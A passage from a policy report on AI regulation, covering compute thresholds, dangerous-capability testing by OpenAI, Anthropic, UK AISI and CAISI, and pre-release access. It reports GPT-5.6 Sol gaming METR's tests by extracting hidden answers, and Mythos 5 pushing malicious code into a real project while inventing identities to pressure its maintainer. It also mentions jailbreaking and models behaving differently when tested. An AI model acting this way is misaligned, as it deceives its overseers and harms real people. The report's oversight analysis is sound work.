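Sales records could help regulators estimate the number of chips. So could a site's electricity use, which the utility knows, since engineers know roughly how much power each chip needs. Cloud companies know who rented their chips and for how long, but a developer that owns its data centres has no separate cloud company for the regulator to ask. Toner and Fist suggest "know your customer" rules, under which cloud companies would identify their largest customers and get statements of how those customers plan to use the compute. They also warn that heavy rules could push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which are harder to track.

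Suppose an official establishes that a site has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, but still has to guess the other figures. The ranges here are invented.

| Unknown | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the training run | 60 days | 120 days |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the site's chips used for this run | 25% | 100% |
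| Resulting training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

The high estimate is about 13 times the low one. The true figure could exceed even the high estimate, because these chips can do roughly twice as many operations a second with less precise numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally. Both estimates are above the EU's threshold, so the Commission would have good grounds to ask why the developer had not notified it. The American threshold lies between the two estimates, so a state official would need the developer's records to determine whether the true figure exceeds it.

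The Commission faced a small version of this problem in its own examples. For two of the eight models, it took the number of chip-hours from the model's published documentation and assumed that the chips ran at 50% of peak speed. For one of them, this gave 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but assuming 30% would have given 3.9 × 10^23. For the other six, it used the numbers of parameters and training tokens. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish any of these figures, so an outsider may have to estimate all of them for a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private).

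This uncertainty also affects counts of how many models a law covers, which can only be approximate where developers have not disclosed their compute. Maldonado names Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP. Crowell & Moring put the current number at only a handful. The research group Epoch AI, whose projections Maldonado cites, expects roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

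### Why compute is a weak sign of danger

Even an exact compute figure from the developer would be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, enough to cross the American threshold, would take 4 × 10^25 next year and 1.3 × 10^25 the year after. After three years it would take 4.4 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold as well. To keep covering models with that ability, lawmakers would have to cut their threshold by two thirds every year.

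Rising spending, by contrast, is a reason to raise a compute threshold. As developers use more compute, a fixed threshold catches more models, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Toner and Fist note that people use "frontier" both for models at the cutting edge and for models above a certain level of risk. Lawmakers should raise the threshold as spending grows if they want to follow the cutting edge, but lower it as methods improve if they want to catch a fixed level of danger.

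California's yearly review is supposed to keep the definition at the frontier, so it will probably raise the threshold. Yet SB 53's opening findings acknowledge that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that new legislation may then be needed.

None of these thresholds count the compute a model uses to answer queries. Maldonado notes that this compute makes up much of the cost of newer reasoning models, because they work through many intermediate steps before each answer. A user who pays for more steps may get a better answer from the same model, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

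Distillation may be a bigger gap. A small model that learns from a large one can gain much of its ability with a fraction of the compute, and the Commission does not count the compute that went into training the large model. Suppose a developer uses a 500-billion-parameter model, which took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, to write a trillion tokens of private training text. At about two operations per parameter per token, that takes 10^24 FLOP. The developer then trains a 50-billion-parameter model on this text and another 11 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model's total is 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold. The Commission could still designate it, but would first need a reason to look at it.

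Better methods, more compute per answer and distillation let a developer release a model that is more capable than its predecessor but took less compute to train. If training compute were the only test, the developer could have legal duties for the older model but not for its more dangerous successor.

The duties also give developers a reason to keep their compute count low. Toner and Fist compare this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. EU and Californian lawmakers have made it harder to split up training in the same way by counting later stages along with the first. The Commission also adds up the compute behind any models that a developer merges.

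### Using compute to decide whom to examine

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms. Koessler and colleagues propose using compute only to pick out the models worth testing, and using the tests to inform the decision about safeguards. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold would then have to do some paperwork and have the model tested. Toner and Fist took a similar view in 2023. They thought it was too early to prescribe particular safety measures, but that the government could start with a register where developers report their largest models' compute, test results and security practices.

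This is a good defence of using a compute threshold as a filter, but current laws use it for more than that. In the EU, a developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must assess and reduce risk, even if no official has examined the model. The EU's rebuttal and designation procedures can correct some errors. In California, officials can recommend a new definition to the legislature, but SB 53 gives them no procedure for exempting a harmless model or adding a dangerous one below the threshold.

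A different defence of the American laws is that they mostly require developers to publish information. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. If the duties are light, covering a few harmless models does little damage. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because its developer may then tell the state nothing about it.

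A compute threshold has the strengths and weaknesses of other specific rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that such rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but can quickly go out of date. It recommends starting mostly with broad principles and close oversight, and making the rules more specific as regulators gain expertise. A fixed compute threshold suits a regulator with few experts, but that regulator may struggle to tell when the threshold needs changing.

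Maldonado would replace the fixed number with a definition based on capabilities, which Congress would direct CAISI to write in consultation with the private sector and update regularly. EU law already does part of this, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. That comparison has a weakness, because a model that can help someone make a weapon remains just as dangerous after more advanced models appear. Maldonado's definition would instead be based on the capabilities relevant to the catastrophic risks that the laws address.

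A capability-based definition would give a public body the final say on which abilities matter, though developers would be consulted. It would also lose much of the convenience of a compute threshold, because a company can forecast its compute before training but can't be sure what the finished model will be able to do. SB 53 directs California's reviewers to favour simple definitions that a company can apply before training, and a capability-based definition would do badly on both criteria.

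Regulators could combine the two approaches by requiring developers above a compute threshold to notify CAISI and let it test the model, then basing the heavier duties on the results. CAISI would still need much more money and a way to find dangerous models below the threshold. If it tested ten new models a year and did nothing else, its present budget would provide $1 million for each.

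## Testing whether a model is dangerous

If lawmakers base the heavier duties on what a model can do, someone has to test its capabilities. A capability threshold is only a written description, such as Anthropic's about "significantly" helping people with basic technical training to make a weapon. To turn it into a test, an evaluator has to describe how an attack might happen, choose tasks that represent its hard parts, get the model to perform as well as it can on them, score the attempts and decide what score is too high. A public body can do most of this alone, but it usually needs the developer's help to get the best performance from a closed model.

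### From a sentence to a score

Testers call the description of the attack a threat scenario. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports its tests on a model it released in September, lists three for cyberattacks: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial controls, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions. For biological weapons, OpenAI wrote three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It showed them to a few outside experts but did not publish them, because they might help an attacker. A government can write scenarios like these without a developer's help, and its intelligence agencies probably know more about the attackers than developers do.

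For biological weapons, testers have to use harmless substitute tasks. OpenAI assumes that beginners mostly lack practical laboratory skill, so it tests whether a model can spot what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Tests for cyberattacks can be much more realistic, because a tester can build an imitation of a company's network and let the model attack it.

Public bodies already write their own tasks. UK AISI has a suite of 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. CAISI wrote a software-engineering benchmark and found that GLM-5.2, a model from China's Z.ai, did much worse on it than Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

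Unpublished tasks have a big advantage over published ones, which may be in a model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, but OpenAI suspects that memorization inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and broke in using a different one from its training data. OpenAI then built a second set from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. A regulator can avoid the problem by keeping its tasks secret, as the US National Security Agency does with its classified test, though developers then can't check whether the tasks are fair.

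A public body most needs help with elicitation. Models do better when testers let them work for longer. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each short task so that it can compare results over time. The limit makes models look weaker than they are. UK AISI allows 100 million tokens on its imitation networks and expects scores would keep rising beyond that. In some of its own tests of Astra, OpenAI let the model run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants for more than a day.

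Testers also have to get past the model's refusals and the filters around it. If the developer has published the model's weights, a public body can try to remove the refusals through further training. For a closed model, the public body needs the developer to supply a version without refusals, and it may also need advice on the software that lets the model use tools. OpenAI gave METR both for GPT-5.6 Sol.

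A model without filters can be dangerous to test. In one exercise, UK AISI ran seven models 122 times on two imitation networks, giving them access to the open internet and switching off the developers' cyber filters. The institute has since published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during a cyber test, and on 1 October 2026 it described changes to the security of its test systems. A regulator that wants strong elicitation therefore also needs secure systems to contain the models it tests.

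The way a test is scored can change the verdict. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions and a cut-off of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%, which is below the cut-off, but it declined to answer another 16 fully. OpenAI counts refusals as right answers, to be cautious, which raises the score to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's biological abilities, excludes refused questions in its own tests. That method would give Astra 38 out of 44 here, or 86%. A regulator can choose its own scoring method, but it needs the individual answers to apply it, and only the developer has those when the developer has run the test.

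The last step in testing is to set the cut-off for calling a model dangerous. OpenAI rates dangerous abilities as High or, above that, Critical. To decide whether a model rates High in biology, it compares the model's scores on four tests with those of human experts.

| Test | How OpenAI set the cut-off | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | Estimated 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
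| Errors in published lab procedures, 108 questions | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, 60 questions | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures, 156 questions | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed the cut-off on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. With 12 scientists, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so one or two different recruits could have changed the cut-off noticeably. The rating also depends on how the results are combined. If a model had to pass every cut-off to be High, Astra would not have been. OpenAI also believes that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and it may drop them.

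The cut-offs for Critical in biology have an even weaker basis. OpenAI uses four tests of whether a model can predict how proteins and viruses behave, and for three of them it says setting a cut-off is difficult. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for one test. On a test that involves ranking variants of a virus shell, Astra scored 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.6, and it would have exceeded the cut-off if the experts had preferred 0.5.

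A public body could survey 14 experts as well as OpenAI can. It could also try to connect the cut-off to a stated amount of risk, which OpenAI's method does not do. Knowing that a model beats four out of five virologists on a written test gives us little idea of how much more likely an attack has become.

### OpenAI's finding on GPT-6 Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. ("Hardened" means that the owner has added extra defences.) In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026)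 that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

The main evidence came from OpenAI's own security experts. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, and were not allowed to offer it any ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the version of the browser it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. The experts asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a second test, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control within 12 hours.

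Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found serious flaws in browsers, phones and a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Whether this amounts to "many" hardened systems is a matter of judgement. To its credit, OpenAI decided that it did, even though the finding obliged it to add safeguards and it had already delayed parts of the model's development. A company that wanted the opposite verdict could have kept the model at High under the same definition and evidence by citing Irregular's results on fully hardened targets.

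OpenAI wrote the definition, ran most of the tests and reached the conclusion. Its leadership also decided, on the advice of an internal safety group, that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. Irregular supplied evidence but had no decision-making power. Outsiders can't easily repeat the two decisive tests because OpenAI is withholding the product names and attack details while the flaws may still be unfixed. Withholding them is sensible, but a regulator would want to see them in confidence.

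A public body with access to the model could run the browser test itself. Browsers are easy to obtain, and a few skilled people would need to supervise the test for several days. The body would also need to define in advance how many systems count as "many" and which protections a system must have to count as hardened.

### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic training make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the company's policy, records that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it could save even experts a lot of time. Anthropic later treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

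Anthropic divides the work much as OpenAI does. It wrote both thresholds, ran evaluations under its own policy and drew the conclusions. CB-2 shows how much a threshold depends on its wording. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, the threshold used to cover assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model has to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The site found the change in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May.

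In June, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had not reached CB-2, but described this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That level of help is well below the threshold as newly worded. The judgment would have been much harder to defend under the old wording, which described something close to significant help for a capable team. Anthropic may well have had the stricter meaning in mind all along, and the change may have had nothing to do with Mythos 5, but readers can't tell from the published documents.

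### What the public institutes have found

UK AISI's best-known test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

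Anthropic later gave UK AISI a newer version of the same model. It finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it completed a second imitation network, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed to complete. UK AISI points out that a model can improve noticeably between versions without any new release. A regulator that approves a product after testing an early version may therefore have tested a weaker model than the one customers get.

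These results show real ability, but against easy targets. The simulated network has no staff watching for intruders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has a way in, but it can't say whether the model could beat good defences. Regulators therefore couldn't use this test to decide whether a model is Critical under OpenAI's definition, which requires hardened targets. The institute is building networks with active defenders.

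A regulator will have to keep building new test tasks as models improve. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. The longest task in its suite takes an expert 12 hours. At the February pace, models would go from reliably completing three-hour tasks to reliably completing 12-hour ones in under ten months. Mythos Preview has already completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A law that named a particular set of tasks would quickly go out of date, so a regulator needs the power to replace the tasks while keeping the threshold.

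CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The count doesn't show how thorough each assessment was. In one published evaluation, CAISI put the general capabilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, about 8 months behind the frontier. On 70 short cyber tasks, UK AISI found the same model roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out 5 months earlier. The two figures are compatible because the institutes tested different things, but each on its own would give a different impression of how far behind the model is.

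Comparing a model with the leaders doesn't measure how dangerous it is, and neither does the EU's comparison with the most advanced models. Such comparisons do show that public bodies can test openly available models on their own authority. In July 2026, a joint comparison by the two institutes found that Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, was well below the most capable recent models at cyber tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, only eleven days after the model's release.

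The AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so the AI Office doesn't have to build a laboratory of this kind. The supply of such experts is limited, and some of the best known, including METR, SecureBio and Irregular, already work with developers to test models. The AI Office would need to ask about those ties before relying on these groups.

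### What three successes in ten attempts can prove

A result of 3 out of 10 does not mean that the model succeeds 30% of the time. It could be a weaker model that was lucky or a stronger one that was unlucky. The exact 95% interval shows how far luck could stretch. Its lower end is the success rate at which a model would finish three or more attempts only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which it would finish three or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

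- lower end: P(3 or more successes in 10) = 0.025 at a true rate of about 7%
- upper end: P(3 or fewer successes in 10) = 0.025 at a true rate of about 65%

The earlier version of Mythos Preview might finish the attack as rarely as one time in fifteen or as often as nearly two times in three. The later version finished 6 of 10 attempts, giving an interval of about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier version's. If both versions were equally good and finished nine of twenty attempts between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The later version also completed the second network, which is better evidence that it had improved. Such counts can easily change. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and UK AISI later gave 3 of 10.

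This makes it hard to set a pass mark. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that can finish the attack at least half the time, and it tests this by running ten attempts and flagging any model that succeeds in five or more. The test would miss a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% about 38% of the time. It would wrongly flag a model with a true rate of 30% about 15% of the time.

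The regulator could instead put the burden of proof on the developer and treat a model as above the threshold unless the whole interval lies below 50%. To pass, the model could then finish no more than one of ten attempts, or 39 of 100. More attempts make the test fairer to the developer as well as safer for the public.

A regulator can afford more attempts in cyber tests. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, 100 attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost $100,000, or about 1% of CAISI's yearly budget. But a laboratory trial with people can take months and still be inconclusive. Suppose 150 beginners take part and half of them use the model. If 8 succeed with it and 4 without, the model seems to double the success rate, but the usual 95% interval runs from a fall of more than a third to a sixfold rise. A regulator whose rule forbids more than a doubling would still not know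 whether the model exceeded that limit.

A regulator also has to decide which success rate to use. An attacker can often try again, and a model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, if the attempts are independent. On one set of ten long attack tasks, Irregular found that Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Astra would therefore exceed an 80% threshold if the regulator counted the tasks it solved at least once, but not if the regulator used the average success rate.

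### One model, three measurements

More attempts don't help when testers are unsure what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

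| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The largest is more than twenty times the smallest, so a regulator with a threshold at, say, 40 hours could place the model above or below it using the same set of attempts. The right way to count probably depends on the danger. A stolen answer shows little about whether a model could do weeks of AI research unaided, so it makes sense to count it as a failure when testing for that. But a model that finds its way into files it was not supposed to see has shown some of the skill cyberattacks require. A regulator could choose the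 counting rule for each threshold before anyone runs the test. Models may also behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them, which no scoring rule can correct for.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because its own measurement had failed, it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI shared. Even an outside tester with real expertise and good access therefore depended on the developer for much of its evidence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the published account. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, and it warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

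### Money, staff and computers

New tests cost money, and the public institutes' budgets differ widely. A Bloomberg columnist in Mint put UK AISI's budget at about £66 million a year. The columnist also reported that it received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CAISI's $10 million is less than an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, at about $1.30 to the pound, even though most of the developers whose models both institutes test are based in the United States.

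Computing power matters less for testing than for training, but it still limits how many models an institute can test and how long it can run them. AI Tech Connect, an unofficial site, reports that UK AISI runs its evaluations mainly on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol with 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips. With a machine like that, an institute can run open models itself and keep its secret tasks on its own premises. Closed models usually stay on the developer's computers, so the institute has to send its tasks there, and the developer could in principle read them.

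The British institute can afford to write scenarios, build networks and run hundreds of attempts. CAISI could probably do this well for one kind of danger at a time. Neither could afford the largest of the laboratory trials described earlier, nor could any developer.

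## Getting access to models before release

A public institute can't test a closed model before release unless the developer gives it access, however well funded the institute is. Developers have mostly given access under voluntary agreements. The European Union has given itself legal powers to demand it, and British MPs want similar powers for a new regulator.

### What testers need

Testers need the model early enough for their findings to affect the release. If they get it on launch day, customers will already depend on it by the time testers can say whether the release was a mistake. If the model changes after the first test, they also need to test the version that customers will get.

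Testers also need a version with reduced safeguards, because refusals hide what a model can do. Suppose a model answers 5 of 100 dangerous questions and refuses the rest. A tester can't tell whether it could have answered the other 95, which would matter a great deal if someone later bypassed the safeguards or stole the weights. Testers can sometimes break the safeguards themselves. In February 2026, AISI described an automated method of producing "universal jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question) that worked against the best-defended systems. But breaking safeguards is slow, skilled work, and a failed attempt shows little about what the model can do. It also helps testers to know how the safeguards work. Anthropic and OpenAI have given AISI details of theirs, along with non-public software tools.

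Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and companies often show customers only a summary of this reasoning. The full text can help explain odd behaviour. In July 2026, UK AISI asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model failed at first, then submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI found that the model often treated real targets as simulated in its reasoning. A tester who saw only the model's actions would have missed this. But the reasoning is imperfect evidence, because a model may not write down everything that influences its behaviour.

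Knowing how a model was trained helps testers interpret a low score. Some developers try to make a model safer by removing dangerous biology from its training data. UK AISI studied this method in openly available protein models and found that it worked but that further training might undo it. Testers who know about the missing data can train the model on it and test again, where they might otherwise take the low score at face value.

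The last requirement is enough time to test the model. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing. Automated cyber tests could fit into the 30-day review window in US Executive Order 14409, but a laboratory trial with hundreds of beginners could not.

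| What the tester needs | Who can supply it for a closed model | Who can supply it once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| The model before release | Only the developer | Nobody, because the release has already happened |
| A version with reduced safeguards | The developer, unless the tester can break the safeguards | The tester, through further training |
| The full written reasoning | Usually only the developer | The tester, by running the model |
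| Training details | Only the developer | Only the developer, apart from what it publishes |
| Time before release | The developer, or a law that delays release | Nobody |

Deep access also creates risks for the developer. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, examined how outside evaluators get into frontier models and compared kinds of access by the risk they carry. Louise Marie Hurel, who co-wrote the report, lists leaks of intellectual property, tampering with the model and exploitation by state-backed hackers. In Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, she describes these risks as poorly mapped. A developer may therefore have a sound security reason to refuse some requests, but it could also cite security to avoid scrutiny. A regulator with secure premises and vetted staff would be harder to refuse on those grounds.

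### Voluntary agreements in Britain and the United States

At the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, companies agreed to let the new British institute test their models before release. In May 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* raised concerns that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models. The MPs wanted the next government to name any company that refused access and publish the company's reasons.

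Access improved after that. AISI had announced an agreement in April 2024 for the British and American institutes to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. UK AISI signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in May 2026. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had tested Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In August, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

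CAISI has agreements with five American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with it in 2025, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* cites a report that the three new agreements call for models with reduced or disabled safeguards, so that CAISI can look for abilities that matter to national security. The three companies signed a day after the New York Times reported that the White House was considering tighter oversight of the industry, so they may have preferred voluntary testing to the prospect of compulsory testing.

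These agreements have given public testers better access than most laws would have, including software tools and safeguard details that a regulator might not have known to ask for. They also suit the developers, who get skilled testing at public expense. But the agreements don't entitle either institute to access a model.

### The Mythos 5.1 case

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a group of companies that use its models to find and fix software flaws. Just over a week later, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model for testing before release, although comparable American organisations had.

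The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the main point in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear at release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". So Anthropic had not singled out the British institute.

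Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision at the time. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Later in September, unnamed sources told Politico that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back their newest models from foreign partners until American authorities had tested them. Those models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. An unnamed senior American official told Politico that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

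If so, the policy could explain the decision on Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which draws on a Telegraph report, presents the policy as the cause, but Anthropic has not confirmed this, and Politico's account concerned later models. UK AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. This fits the official's claim only if the American review of Astra had finished first or OpenAI had not followed the policy.

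The British government's response was mild. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic, and pointed to the Astra test (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* included blunter reactions. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more decisions like this one, and thought any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

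Anthropic still agreed to some outside scrutiny. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on the day the story spread, the company promised an evaluator that had examined incidents at OpenAI "wide-ranging access".

In October, the White House reportedly reversed its policy after Narayan lobbied it. On 12 October he said UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The announcement did not list all the models, so it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. But UK AISI and Anthropic kept working together, and on 23 October they published their review of Mythos 5's attack on the software project.

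The immediate loss was probably modest, since only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1 and the institute knew its predecessor well. The larger problem for a regulator is that access stopped without anyone breaking a law or an enforceable contract. Access apparently resumed because a minister persuaded a foreign government to reverse its decision.

### The European Union's legal powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to investigate general-purpose models and enforce the AI Act's rules on them. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents and other information from a developer, stating why and setting a deadline. If the answers aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, it can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. For an evaluation, it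 can require access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the main rules, refusing access or supplying misleading information.

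UK AISI and CAISI have nothing like this. But the EU AI Act doesn't require developers to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. Signatories to the Code of Practice must give the office a report on the model's risks by the time they put it on the market, which may leave the office little time to act before customers have the model. If the office first learns from that report that a model is dangerous, it would probably have to order a withdrawal rather than prevent the release.

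The Act doesn't guarantee good access either. A developer can comply with a demand for access to its programming interface without explaining how to get the best performance from the model. The AI Office could ask for a version with reduced safeguards, but it would have to rely on the developer to produce one and describe the changes accurately. Officials who have never worked with a model may not know which records to ask for, and although the prospect of a fine discourages a developer from lying, it doesn't make the developer volunteer information that they haven't requested.

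European bodies still negotiate for access too. In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks with Anthropic, but it didn't get Mythos 5.1, according to a Bloomberg report that TNW cites. This suggests that Anthropic was treating European and British testers in much the same way, although only the EU had a law in force. But ENISA doesn't have the AI Office's powers, so its talks with Anthropic didn't test that law.

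### Models that stay inside the company

Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies to a model that a company is still testing or uses only for its own work. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market. He concludes that the rules may not cover incidents in a company's own test environment.

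The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports him, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Recital 97, which exempts some models used purely for internal processes, adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Article 55 also requires developers of those models to assess risks that may come from their development as well as their sale or use, and the duty to notify the Commission about a model can arise before training ends.

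The two readings could treat a model differently if its developer uses it internally without selling it. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and uses it until July to write software and run experiments. It then sells a smaller, weaker model trained on the first one's answers. On Huijts' reading, the AI Office could probably examine only the weaker model. On the broader reading, the developer would have had duties for the stronger model all along. Even then, a regulator would need to know that the stronger model existed, and there would be no product to alert outsiders to it.

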